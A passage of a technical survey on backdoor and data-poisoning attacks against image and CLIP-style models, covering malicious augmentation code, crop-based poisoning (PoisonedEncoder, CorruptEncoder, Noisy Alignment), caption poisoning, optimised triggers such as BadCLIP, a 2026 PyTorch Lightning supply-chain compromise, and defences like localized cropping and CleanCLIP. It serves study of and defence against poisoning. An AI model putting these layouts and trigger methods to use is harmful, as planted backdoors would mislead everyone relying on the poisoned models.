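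Reordering the training data can also ruin a model, without any backdoor. When the attacker sorted images by how badly the surrogate classified them and filled the batches in that order, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about the level of random guessing.

### Choosing AugMix's random numbers

The AugMix augmentation applies several random chains of simple changes to an image and blends the results with the original. AugMix normally draws the blending weights at random, but malicious code can choose them instead. Rance and colleagues tuned these weights in 200 small steps per batch until the gradient of the clean images resembled that of a poisoned batch. Unmodified AugMix could have produced all of the resulting images, and their labels are correct.

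This search matched the poisoned gradient more closely than Shumailov and colleagues' random sampling did. After ten clean epochs and ten malicious batches, the ASR was 95.77% at a batch size of 128, and clean accuracy was 4.7 points lower than without the attack. The table below shows both papers' main results, with the best ASR for each form of the data-ordering attack.

| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy without / with attack | ASR |
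|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and changed label | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% / 94.66% | 100% |
| Malicious generator, trigger for half of the chosen class | MNIST | 99.25% / 83.30% | 99.65% |
| Malicious generator, same setting | Omniglot, 50 classes | 84.14% / 29.66% | 53.33% |
| Data ordering, access to the model | CIFAR-10 | 79.60% / 78.46% | 91.03% |
| Data ordering, surrogate only | CIFAR-10 | 81.69% / 81.54% | 68.07% |
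| AugMix weights, surrogate only | CIFAR-10 | 83.83% / 79.10% | 95.77% |

Rance and colleagues present the AugMix result as an improvement on the earlier 91%, but the gap is smaller than the variation between target classes in the earlier work, and the two papers attacked different networks. Their surrogate also shared the victim model's architecture, which an attacker who can't see the model would have to guess. Both papers measured the backdoor after a final run of malicious batches, so these figures don't show whether it would survive further clean training.

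### What carries over to contrastive learning

None of these experiments involved contrastive learning, so most of what follows is inferred from how the pipeline works. However, one contrastive experiment comes close to testing these inferences.

The rotation attack can't carry over directly because there is no label to change. If the malicious code only added random rotations to the views, the attack would probably fail because the encoder would learn to ignore rotation, just as it learns to ignore colour tints.

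However, augmentation code has more control in contrastive learning than in supervised training, because it creates the positive pairs. The loss treats the two views the code returns as a match, even if they come from different images. Malicious code could receive a photograph of a dog and return one crop of the dog and one crop of a lorry with the trigger. This pair would act like a false label. The generator attack is the easiest to adapt to contrastive learning, since a generator that turns a one into a triggered zero would produce this kind of pair if a trainer used it to make views.

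*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* tests such pairs in an experiment called oracle poisoning. In each batch, the attacker adds pairs that consist of an unrelated image with the trigger and a clean image of the target class. The training objective then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{cl}}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{cl}}\big(f(T_1(x_s \oplus p)),\ f(T_2(x_r))\big)\right]$$

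The first part is the usual contrastive loss on clean pairs. In the second part, x_s is the unrelated image, p is the trigger, x_r is the target-class image, and T₁ and T₂ are ordinary random augmentations. The attacker changes the pairs but keeps the form of the loss.

On ImageNet-100, oracle poisoning reached an ASR of 96.1% to 98.5% with MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam and SimCLR. In the same comparison, Saha and colleagues' patch attack, which changes only stored images, reached 33.9% to 70.2%, and clean accuracy was similar for both. (These figures for the patch attack are much higher than the averages Saha and colleagues reported themselves.)

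The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where oracle poisoning reached 69.3% to 79.5% and the patch attack reached 40.1% to 69.2%. With MoCo v2, the advantage was less than two points, and clean accuracy was 66.5% under oracle poisoning and 82.0% under the patch attack. A trainer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice the drop under oracle poisoning.

The mismatched pairs also remove a weakness of the patch attack. If both views of a poisoned image show a dog, the encoder can match them by the dog without linking the patch to dogs. This may be why Saha and colleagues' attack became much weaker when they allowed the patch in only one view. In oracle poisoning, one view might show a panda with the trigger and the other a clean dog, so the encoder can match them only by associating the trigger with dogs and ignoring the panda.

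The paper classifies oracle poisoning as an attack by someone who controls training, because it requires access to the batches as the program assembles them. Code that makes the views has this access, so a malicious augmentation library could probably carry out a similar attack, though the paper did not test this.

Such a library would also need its own images of the target class, or a small classifier to find them, because the dataset has no labels. It would have to keep images from one call to the next, since an augmentation function often receives one image at a time. Rance and colleagues' AugMix attack also stores information between calls. They consider this a minor limitation because augmentation code is commonly a wrapper around the whole dataset.

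The attacks that match gradients are harder to transfer to contrastive learning. In InfoNCE, the gradient for one image depends on the other images in the batch, which serve as its negatives. The attacker's surrogate would also have to reproduce those interactions, and the supervised results don't show how well it could.

### How an attacker could get into the code

In April 2026, attackers put malicious code into PyTorch Lightning, a popular framework for training models. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that they took over the publisher's account and released versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on 30 April through PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In pytorch-lightning* (2026), the root cause was still under investigation on 12 May.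 OSV's vulnerability database entry, *PYSEC 2026 508* (2026), rates the incident's severity 9.8 out of 10.

The malicious code ran as soon as a developer imported the package, according to *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026). It started a background process, downloaded other software and ran a large, disguised program that stole credentials. None of these accounts mentions tampering with models. But code that runs when a training program imports it could also replace that program's augmentation function, so the incident shows that attackers can obtain the access these backdoors need.

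Datasets have also given attackers a way to run code. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes how Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, let a dataset include its own loading script, which the standard loading function ran by default.

An attacker can reorder training data from even more places. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, the code that samples images and the code that fetches them in advance. Different people may control each of these in a large training run.

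### What would each check miss?

In 2020, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* called manual code review the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks. A careful reviewer could spot a function that rotates images and resets their labels, or an augmentation that trains a surrogate model. A reviewer of contrastive code could also check that both views come from the same image. But some legitimate methods deliberately pair different images, as MSF does with nearest neighbours, so such pairs do not prove an attack. Code review would also miss malicious weights in a generator.

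Automated tests offer little protection against malicious code if they check only the format of the output. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that even widely used repositories often rely on basic tests, such as whether an output has the right shape. Code that paired an image of a dog with an image of a lorry containing a backdoor trigger would pass that test.

Pinning a version means telling the installer to use one exact release of a package. A project that had pinned PyTorch Lightning to 2.6.1, the version Sonatype recommends, would not have installed the malicious releases. But pinning doesn't protect a project if the release it chose is already malicious. It also doesn't cover generator weights or loading scripts that the program downloads separately.

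Inspecting augmented batches can reveal some of what code review misses, such as an image of a zero that contains the trigger and is labeled "one". It would not reveal the AugMix or data-ordering attacks, because every image and label is legitimate. A program that counts how often each image appears could detect a data-ordering backdoor that repeats some images and omits others, but it would miss attacks that only rearrange the data.

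Contrastive batches are harder to inspect by eye because unaltered pairs can look unrelated, such as a dog's head and a patch of grass. An inspector would need to see the source image beside its two views, and to check many pairs. If malicious code altered one pair in 200, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain no altered pair about 61% of the time, and a sample of 600 would contain none about 5% of the time. Inspecting only the first batches would miss code that activates later, such as Rance and colleagues' AugMix attack, which began only after ten clean epochs.

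Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show the source of the randomness used to select batches and images. The same could apply to augmentation. If the program recorded its random seeds, a separate, trusted implementation could recreate some batches and compare them with the originals. This should expose a swapped view or a tuned AugMix weight, but not a malicious generator, which would draw the same images both times.

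*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, by Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), compares the results of training instead. A customer sends parts of a training run to several cloud providers and looks for one whose model differs from the others by more than ordinary randomness explains. In a supervised test where half the providers each inserted their own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It assumes that some providers are honest and that the malicious ones do not use identical backdoors. If every provider installed the same compromised augmentation package, all their models could contain the same backdoor, and the comparison would probably miss it.

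## How can random cropping be made to produce harmful positive pairs?

An attacker who can only add images to the dataset can create harmful positive pairs by putting a trigger and an object of the target class, such as a dog, in the same image. The training program takes two random crops of that image and treats them as a match. If one crop shows only the dog and the other shows only the trigger, training pulls the trigger's features towards those of dogs. Malicious code can instead pair a triggered image directly with an image of the target class.

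The patch and ripple attacks and Zhou and colleagues' attack on clustering seem to depend mainly on pairs in which both views show the trigger. The attacks in this section need the trigger in one view and the target class in the other. They imitate oracle poisoning, in which the attacker inserts such pairs directly into the batches.

### How often do two crops show one thing each?

Suppose a random crop of a poisoned image shows only the object with probability p and only the trigger with probability q. Two independent crops form a harmful pair if the first shows the object and the second the trigger, or the other way round. Each order has probability pq, so the total is:

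$$\Pr(\text{harmful pair}) = 2pq$$

If p and q are both 0.3, the probability of a harmful pair is 0.18. No crop can show only the object and also only the trigger, so p and q add up to at most 1. This probability is therefore at most 0.5, which it reaches when p and q are both 0.5.

The attacker also needs p and q to be balanced. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, the probability is 0.16, which is lower than the 0.18 when both are 0.3, even though 90% of the crops show exactly one of the two things, compared with 60% when both are 0.3.

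An attack can work even if a poisoned image has a low probability of producing a harmful pair in any one epoch, because the program draws new crops every epoch. With 650 poisoned images, 200 epochs and a probability of 0.18, the encoder would train on about 23,400 harmful pairs.

### PoisonedEncoder: making the encoder confuse one chosen image

Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, used this idea for targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. The attacker chooses a particular image and a wrong class for it. For example, they might want a traffic-sign classifier to read one photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit. Formally, the attacker looks for a set of poisoned images X_p that solves:

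$$\max_{X_p}\ \frac{1}{|X_r|}\sum_{x_r \in X_r}\cos\big(f^{*}(x_t),\, f^{*}(x_r)\big), \qquad f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\, L_{\text{cl}}(X_c\cup X_p;\, f)$$

Here x_t is the chosen image, X_r is a set of reference images from the target class, and X_c is the clean training data. The first expression is the attacker's goal, to make the chosen image's features as similar as possible to those of the reference images. The second describes the victim's training, which produces the encoder f* by minimising the contrastive loss L_cl on both clean and poisoned images.

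The attacker can't solve this step by step because they don't know the clean data, the architecture or the loss. As a shortcut, Liu and colleagues join the chosen image to a reference image, side by side or one above the other, in four possible layouts. When two crops fall on different halves, the victim's training makes their representations more similar, as the attacker wants.

Such crops are a minority. In these experiments, each crop covers between 8% and 100% of the image, and a crop larger than half the image must include part of both halves. If crop areas are spread evenly over that range, at least 54% of crops include part of both halves. By the formula above, at most about 10% of pairs can then have one crop from each half, although crops that show mostly one half may also help the attacker.

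Liu and colleagues trained encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs. They poisoned 1% of the data and gave the attacker 50 reference images. The downstream classifiers recognised everyday objects and animals (STL10), detected face masks (Facemask), or identified types of land in satellite images (EuroSAT).

| Training data | STL10 | Facemask | EuroSAT |
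|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 70% | 100% | 40% |

Each ASR is the share of chosen images that were misclassified as the class the attacker wanted. Each figure comes from ten trials with one chosen image each, so small differences in the table mean little. Accuracy on other images hardly changed. On STL10, it was 71.8% with a clean encoder and 71.5% with a poisoned one. In a single test on the full ImageNet dataset, the ASR for Facemask was 70%.

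Joining images worked better than blending them. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled data, blends the pixels of the chosen image with those of a reference image. When Liu and colleagues applied it to contrastive learning, its ASR was 20 to 30 points lower than that of joining in every case. The average similarity between the chosen image and the reference images was 0.18 for a clean encoder, 0.46 for one trained on blended images and 0.69 for one trained on joined images.

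The attack also depends on how well the later classifier recognises the target class. For most target classes in STL10, the classifier gave every chosen image the label the attacker wanted, but it did so for only 11% of images when the target was dog and 56% when it was monkey. It was right only about half the time on clean images of these two classes. If a classifier doesn't recognise dogs reliably, moving a photograph towards dogs in feature space may not make it label the photograph as a dog.

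### CorruptEncoder: where to put the object and the trigger

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces CorruptEncoder, an attack that uses crops to plant a backdoor that works on any image with the trigger. The attacker needs only three reference images from the target class and doesn't know the victim's training settings. The attacker cuts the object out of a reference image, pastes it onto an unrelated background and adds the trigger elsewhere in the picture. Cutting out the object prevents the encoder from linking the trigger to the object's original surroundings, such as grass or furniture.

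The researchers then worked out which layout produces the most harmful pairs. For square crops with sides of length s, let p₁(s) be the probability that a crop lies entirely within the object, and p₂(s) the probability that a crop contains the whole trigger and none of the object. They maximise the average of the product over all crop sizes up to the largest that fits, S:

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

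This counts only pairs in which the first crop shows the object, so the probability for either order is twice as high.

For example, a 200 by 200 pixel object might fill the left half of a background 400 pixels wide and 200 high, with a trigger 40 pixels wide in the centre of the empty right half. The left edge of a 120-pixel crop can be anywhere from 0 to 280. The crop lies within the object if its left edge is between 0 and 80, and it contains the trigger without touching the object if its left edge is between 200 and 280. The crop's vertical position makes no difference, because every 120-pixel crop covers the rows that contain the trigger.

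Each probability is therefore 80/280, or about 0.29, and the probability of a harmful pair is about 0.16. Other crop sizes make a harmful pair less likely, because small crops often miss the trigger and large ones rarely fit within either half. Averaged over all sizes, the probability in this example is about 0.045.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a side-by-side layout, the object should touch the outer edge of the picture and the trigger should be in the centre of the remaining space. The background should be no taller than the object, because extra height creates room for crops that show neither the object nor the trigger. The best width, which they calculated numerically, is about twice that of the object. Crops with the trigger tend to include part of the object if the picture is narrower, and more crops show only background if it is wider.

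The experimental results matched this analysis. The attack success rate was highest when the background was twice as wide as the object, and the calculated trigger position worked better than a random one. By default, however, the attack placed the trigger randomly around that position to make the poisoned images harder to detect.

The CorruptEncoder experiments used MoCo v2 to train encoders on 100 ImageNet classes, with 650 of the images (0.5%) poisoned. The downstream tasks were classifying the same 100 classes (A), another 100 ImageNet classes (B), pets and flowers. The last column below shows accuracy on clean images, first with a clean encoder and then with one poisoned by CorruptEncoder.

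| Downstream task | Patch attack ASR | CTRL ASR | PoisonedEncoder with a trigger, ASR | CorruptEncoder ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, set A | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% | 69.3% / 69.6% |
| ImageNet, set B | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% | 60.8% / 61.2% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% | 55.8% / 56.9% |
| Flowers | 1.0% | 18.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% | 70.8% / 69.7% |

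Liu and colleagues designed PoisonedEncoder to make a classifier misread particular images, but this comparison measures how well a trigger works on any image, so the lower figures don't show that PoisonedEncoder fails at its own aim. They had also tested a version with a trigger, which joins reference images to triggered images from other classes. On CIFAR-10 with STL10 as the downstream task, its ASR was 96.5%. That attacker had 50 reference images instead of three, poisoned twice the share of the data and used a trigger that covered about 10% of the image, so the two results do not contradict each other.

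CorruptEncoder also depends on the classifier recognising the reference objects. With only three reference images, an unusual pose or a poor photograph can weaken the attack. An extended version, CorruptEncoder+, adds five more reference images and joins them to the original ones, without a trigger, so that training moves the original objects closer to the rest of their class. When 130 of the 650 poisoned images were made this way, the attack success rate on pets rose from 72.1% to 93.6%. With 390 such images, it was 88.4%, probably because fewer images remained to link the trigger to the object.

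In both papers, the reference images came from the test set of the downstream task. An attacker who collects pictures of dogs online may get images that resemble the victim's data less closely.

### Noisy Alignment: imitating an attacker who controls training

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* starts from a stronger attacker, who can add a term to the training objective. This term pulls an unrelated image with the trigger, such as a panda, directly towards a reference image from the target class, such as a dog. Let u be the vector of the dog and v the vector of the panda with the trigger. The paper splits v into a part that points in the same direction as u and a remainder at right angles to it:

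$$v = \alpha u + v_{\perp}, \qquad \cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_{\perp}\rVert^2}}$$

α measures how far v extends in the direction of the dog, and v⊥ contains everything else, including the features that identify the panda. If α is 0.6 and v⊥ has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. If v⊥ shrinks to length 0.3 and α stays the same, the similarity rises to about 0.89. An attacker can therefore succeed by making the encoder ignore the panda, which the paper calls "noise compression". The paper argues that earlier data-only attacks are weak because they link the trigger to the target class without suppressing the rest of the triggered image.

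The two effects are linked because contrastive training usually scales vectors to length 1, so α can grow only if v⊥ shrinks. Separating them is still useful because it shows why the attacker should put the trigger on varied images from other classes. The encoder then has to match many different pictures to dogs, and the trigger is the only thing those pictures have in common.

An attacker without access to training approximates this objective by placing a reference image next to an unrelated image that carries the trigger. The paper looks for the layout that gives the best chance of three things happening together:

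- One crop contains the trigger and stays within the unrelated image.
- The other crop stays within the reference image.
- The two crops do not overlap, because shared pixels would give the encoder an easier way to match them.

For simplicity, the paper assumes that the two images are the same size. According to its derivation, they should touch, with the trigger in the centre of the unrelated image. Liu and colleagues had tested a similar attack, a version of PoisonedEncoder with a trigger, three years earlier. The paper's new contributions are the explanation and the derived layout.

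On ImageNet-100, the attack used about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data. The table compares its ASR with those of two earlier data-only attacks and of oracle poisoning.

| Attack on ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
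| Oracle poisoning | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |

Poisoning the data worked as well as controlling the batches with SimSiam, but was 33 points behind with SimCLR. Clean accuracy under Noisy Alignment ranged from 66.5% with SimSiam to 79.2% with BYOL, and was within about a point of clean accuracy under the patch attack.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 72.6% to 85.6%, and clean accuracy was 68.3% to 89.9%. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.5% but also reports about 2,500 poisoned images, which is 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The actual rate was therefore probably 5%.

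The attack also succeeded more often with larger triggers. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the ASR was 84.8% for a trigger 50 pixels wide, 53.4% for one of 30 pixels and 0.2% for one of 10. The attack weakened when the downstream data differed from the training data. When encoders trained on ImageNet-100 were used to classify CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was 42.9% with MoCo v2 and 49.8% with SimSiam.

### Why do the results for CorruptEncoder differ so much?

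Zhang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 96.2% for CorruptEncoder with MoCo v2, about 91 points higher than the patch attack. In the Noisy Alignment experiments, the improved CorruptEncoder+ scored only four points higher than the patch attack with MoCo v2 and much lower with BYOL and SimSiam.

Training time may explain part of this. In the appendix of *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, CorruptEncoder's ASR reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. The paper suggests that later training spreads vectors more evenly through the feature space, which weakens the link between the trigger and the reference images. The paper's ASR figures come from the end of 300 epochs of training, while Zhang and colleagues trained their MoCo v2 encoders for 200.

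The difference in training time can't explain why the patch attack did so much better in the later tests. The two groups also used different triggers and sets of classes, and Saha and colleagues had already found that results vary widely between combinations of trigger and class.

The comparison also favours Noisy Alignment because its attacker had, by default, as many reference images as poisoned images (about 650 on ImageNet-100), while CorruptEncoder+ needs only a handful. Noisy Alignment's higher ASR therefore doesn't show that it would be the better choice for an attacker with three photographs of the target class.

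The evidence also conflicts on whether mixing layouts helps. With PoisonedEncoder on CIFAR-10, a single layout gave an ASR of 40% to 60%, and mixing all four gave 80%. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, however, each fixed layout gave about 98%, and choosing layouts at random gave 84.8%. The PoisonedEncoder figures come from only ten trials each, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

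### Can a trainer change the crops?

A trainer could block these attacks by making sure two crops never show different halves of a poisoned image. The simplest way is to stop cropping, but this damages the encoder badly. Each cell in the table gives the figure with ordinary cropping, then the figure after researchers changed the crops.

| Change to cropping | Attack | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
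| No random cropping | PoisonedEncoder, CIFAR-10 | 80% / 10% | 71.5% / 39.1% |
| No random cropping | CorruptEncoder | 89.9% / 2.0% | 61.2% / 31.1% |
| No random cropping | Noisy Alignment | 82.3% / 0.9% | 66.1% / 36.1% |
| Crops cover at least 80% of the image | Noisy Alignment | 82.3% / 0.5% | 66.1% / 42.9% |
| Second crop near the first | CorruptEncoder | 89.9% / 0.9% | 61.2% / 56.3% |

Large crops stop the attack because a crop that covers 80% of the image can't fit within one half. Any minimum crop size above 50% would also prevent this and might preserve more accuracy, although some crops would still show mostly one half. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the range of crop sizes, CorruptEncoder's ASR fell only when accuracy also fell a great deal.

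Localized cropping, their own proposal, reduces accuracy much less. The program takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region slightly and takes the second crop from within it. The two crops then tend to show the same thing, whether that is the object, the trigger or neither. With an enlargement of 20%, the ASR fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, and clean accuracy fell by about five points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 60.8% to 56.2%, when the encoder was trained on data with no poison.

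The amount of enlargement determines the balance between safety and accuracy:

| Enlargement of the first crop's region | Clean accuracy | CorruptEncoder ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary random cropping | 61.2% | 89.9% |

A 50% enlargement restores nearly all the accuracy, but also nearly all of the attack's effectiveness. The encoder seems to benefit from matching distant parts of an image, and the attack relies on the same kind of matching.

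Zhang and colleagues tested localized cropping only against CorruptEncoder and CorruptEncoder+, whose layouts assume ordinary crops. An attacker who expected localized cropping could put the trigger right beside the object, so that one crop might still show the object and a nearby crop the trigger. Localized cropping could also help the patch attack, which works best when both views show the patch, because if one crop contains the patch, a nearby crop probably does too.

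Other changes to the augmentations did not help. ContrastiveCrop uses the encoder's features to find the main content of an image and crops around it. CorruptEncoder's ASR was still 90.8% with this method, because the chosen region included both the object and the trigger. Removing every augmentation except cropping reduced the ASR to 69.3% and clean accuracy to 44.7%.

### PoisonedEncoder's other defences

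Liu and colleagues tested five defences, of which removing random cropping was one. The others leave the crops alone.

The poisoned images all contain the same chosen image, so many of them look alike. Liu and colleagues tried to filter them out by removing exact duplicates, sorting the remaining images into 100 groups by pixel similarity and discarding the four tightest groups. This stopped the basic attack, but the filter missed nearly all the poisoned images when the attacker randomly cropped each image before joining them. The attack success rate stayed high with crops covering 80% of the original width. Rejecting every image made of two joined pictures would also remove harmless data, since Liu and colleagues found similar composites through an ordinary image search.

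Bagging, another defense tested, trains many encoders on small random samples of the data and lets their classifiers vote. Each encoder trains on only a few of the poisoned images, about five on average in this test. With 100 encoders, each trained on 500 images, the attack success rate dropped to zero. But clean accuracy on STL10 also dropped, from 71.5% to 43.1%, because 500 images are too few to train a good encoder.

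Training the finished encoder further on clean images (fine-tuning) reduced the attack success rate without lowering accuracy. The researchers knew which images were clean, but a trainer who scraped the data from the internet would have to collect and check a large clean set by hand.

Early stopping, the remaining defence, reduced PoisonedEncoder's ASR because the attack needs enough epochs to bring the chosen image close to the reference images, but it also reduced the accuracy of the downstream classifiers. Against CorruptEncoder, stopping early could result in a higher ASR, which often peaked in the first 100 epochs and then declined. A trainer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose a safe stopping point from these results.

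## What happens when positive pairs come from outside, as image captions do?

In CLIP-style training, anyone who publishes an image with a caption can create a positive pair. This lets an attacker choose both the image and the text, whereas an attacker who relies on random crops can't choose which parts of an image are paired. For example, someone could post a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball, and training would pull the embeddings of the photograph and caption together. Outsiders can also write other kinds of pairs, such as the queries and passages that train text-retrieval models.

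### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis tested a targeted attack as well as their backdoor. They chose one photograph and one wrong class at random, then added copies of the photograph to the training data with captions they found by searching the dataset for the class name. Some captions fit badly, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but most were good enough for the attack to work.

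Three such pairs among the three million in Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned web images, gave an ASR of 40% in zero-shot classification with 1,000 classes. That is a poisoning rate of 0.0001%, a thousandth of the rate that an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning needed. In a 15-million-image subset of the YFCC collection, 15 poisoned pairs gave an ASR of 20%, half as high at the same poisoning rate. Carlini and Terzis nevertheless conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison.

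The backdoor attack puts the trigger on many different photographs and gives them captions about the target class. It needed 300 of these image-caption pairs to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. The main backdoor experiment took about 10,000 hours of GPU time, so for further tests Carlini and Terzis used a measure that required less compute, which was how much more similar two images with the trigger are to each other than two ordinary images.

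By this measure, 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to three million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, the attack weakened once the dataset grew past a million pairs. So the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data, provided there are enough of them. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters, sometimes worked on models with five million, and always worked on models with 30 million.

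In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) report a much higher attack success rate from fewer pairs, reaching 95% with 75 poisoned pairs in the same three-million-pair dataset. They trained for 64 epochs instead of 30, used smaller batches and always chose "banana" as the target class. Longer training may explain part of the gap, since it gives the model more chances to learn each poisoned pair.

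Carlini and Terzis measure the attacker's effort by the number of images and don't estimate the cost in money, though they say the attack needs little technical skill. They estimate that at the poisoning rates of earlier supervised attacks, an attacker would have to alter about a million images in CLIP's dataset, which they consider unrealistic. At a rate of 0.0001%, the number would be 400. The attacker must still get those images into the dataset, but the automatic cleaning that dataset builders use, such as removing duplicates, is meant to catch noise rather than deliberate evasion.

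### Which encoder moves?

Because CLIP has both an image encoder f and a text encoder g, the attacker faces a problem that doesn't exist in image-only training. For a poisoned pair with image a and caption b, training tries to raise the similarity:

$$f(a)^{\mathsf T} g(b)$$

Training can bring the vectors of an image and its caption closer together by changing the image encoder f to move the image's vector, changing the text encoder g to move the caption's vector, or both. The loss doesn't favour any of these. The attacker in these experiments needs the image encoder to change, because other people will later use it to classify the photograph.

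If every poisoned pair joins the dog photograph to the same sentence about a basketball player, training could move that sentence's embedding towards those of dog pictures and leave the photograph's embedding where it was. A user who later compares the photograph with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a basketball" would then still get the right answer.

Carlini and Terzis therefore use varied captions. If 20 different sentences about basketball accompany the same photograph of a dog, the text encoder would have to move all 20 towards dogs, while the image encoder would only have to move one photograph towards basketball. They argue that the model can learn the second change more easily. Correctly captioned pairs probably help the attacker, because thousands of real basketball pictures keep the text encoder's representation of "basketball" from moving far.

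In the backdoor attack, both the images and the captions vary, so the images share only the trigger, as in Noisy Alignment.

An attacker may also want to corrupt the text encoder, which Carlini and Terzis confirmed is possible. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) generates adversarial captions for use during pre-training. One problem it addresses is that inconsistent backgrounds can make a caption's meaning differ from what the attacker intends.

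### CleanCLIP: training each encoder on its own kind of data

Once a model has learned a false link between a trigger and some captions, more training on clean pairs does little to remove it. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned pairs (0.05%), then trained it further on 100,000 clean pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss. The attack success rate for a visible patch fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Few clean images contain the trigger, so ordinary training barely changes the model's response to it.

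CleanCLIP adds a second loss that never compares images with text. It pulls two versions of the same image together and, separately, two versions of the same caption:

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}$$

L_CLIP is the usual image-caption loss, L_SS is the loss within each kind of data, and the two λs are their weights, both 1 by default. L_SS makes the image encoder use everything that identifies an image, so the trigger has less influence.

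Bansal and colleagues measured this effect on 500 photographs. In a clean model, a photograph and its triggered copy had an average similarity of 0.8. In the poisoned model, it was about 0.19, because the encoder responded to the trigger and largely ignored the rest of the picture. CleanCLIP raised it to about 0.72.

They tested four kinds of poisoned pair. In the table, "blended" means a faint pattern laid over the whole image, and WaNet is the slight bending described earlier. The last row uses banana pictures with their own captions, so the trigger is the only tampering. Accuracy is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

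| Poisoned pairs | ASR before / after CleanCLIP | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, false caption | 99.9% / 10.5% | 19.1% / 18.1% |
| Blended, false caption | 99.5% / 9.8% | 18.3% / 18.1% |
| WaNet, false caption | 99.2% / 0.1% | 18.8% / 18.7% |
| Patch, true caption | 83.6% / 11.1% | 19.3% / 19.0% |

Both losses are necessary. With L_SS alone, the patch's attack success rate fell to 0.9%, but accuracy dropped to 13.1% because the model began to lose the learned match between images and their captions.

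The method also needs many clean pairs. The patch still had an ASR of 53% with 10,000 clean pairs and 50% with 50,000. Clean pairs from a different collection also removed most of the backdoor but reduced accuracy to about 15%. Someone who trained on scraped data would have to find 100,000 unpoisoned pairs without knowing what the attack looked like.

Training on the poisoned data with the same combined loss from the start mostly failed. The attack success rate stayed between 88% and 99% for the three attacks with false captions and fell to almost zero only for the one with true captions. The model keeps learning the false link from the image-caption part of the loss as long as the false pairs remain in the data.

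### BadCLIP: a trigger that already looks like the target

CleanCLIP works best when the trigger has no natural connection to the target class. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) designed a trigger that has one. Before poisoning, they used a clean CLIP model with fixed weights and adjusted the pixels of a small patch until the model scored images with the patch as similar to bananas, the target class.

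They adjust the patch against both of CLIP's encoders:

$$L = L_t + \lambda_1 \max\left(0,\; L_p + \lambda_2 L_n + \eta\right)$$

L_t is low when a triggered image matches captions about bananas better than other captions. L_p is the distance in feature space between triggered images and real photographs of bananas. L_n is the negative of the distance between triggered images and ordinary images of other classes, so lowering it pushes the two groups apart. The second part of the formula drops to zero once the triggered images are closer to the banana photographs than to the ordinary images by a margin of η.

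The two parts are meant to defeat different defences. The patch already resembles banana captions, so the model's weights need to change very little to link the two, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. Because triggered images also lie close to real bananas, training on clean banana pictures tends to keep them there.

Liang and colleagues further trained OpenAI's published CLIP model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs. The last two columns show the attack success rate (ASR) when a linear classifier, trained on 50,000 labelled photographs, replaces zero-shot classification.

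| Attack | Zero-shot ASR | Zero-shot ASR after CleanCLIP | Linear classifier ASR | Linear classifier ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 96.3% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Blended | 97.7% | 18.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TrojanVQA, designed for visual question answering | 98.2% | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 89.6% | 99.1% | 66.4% |

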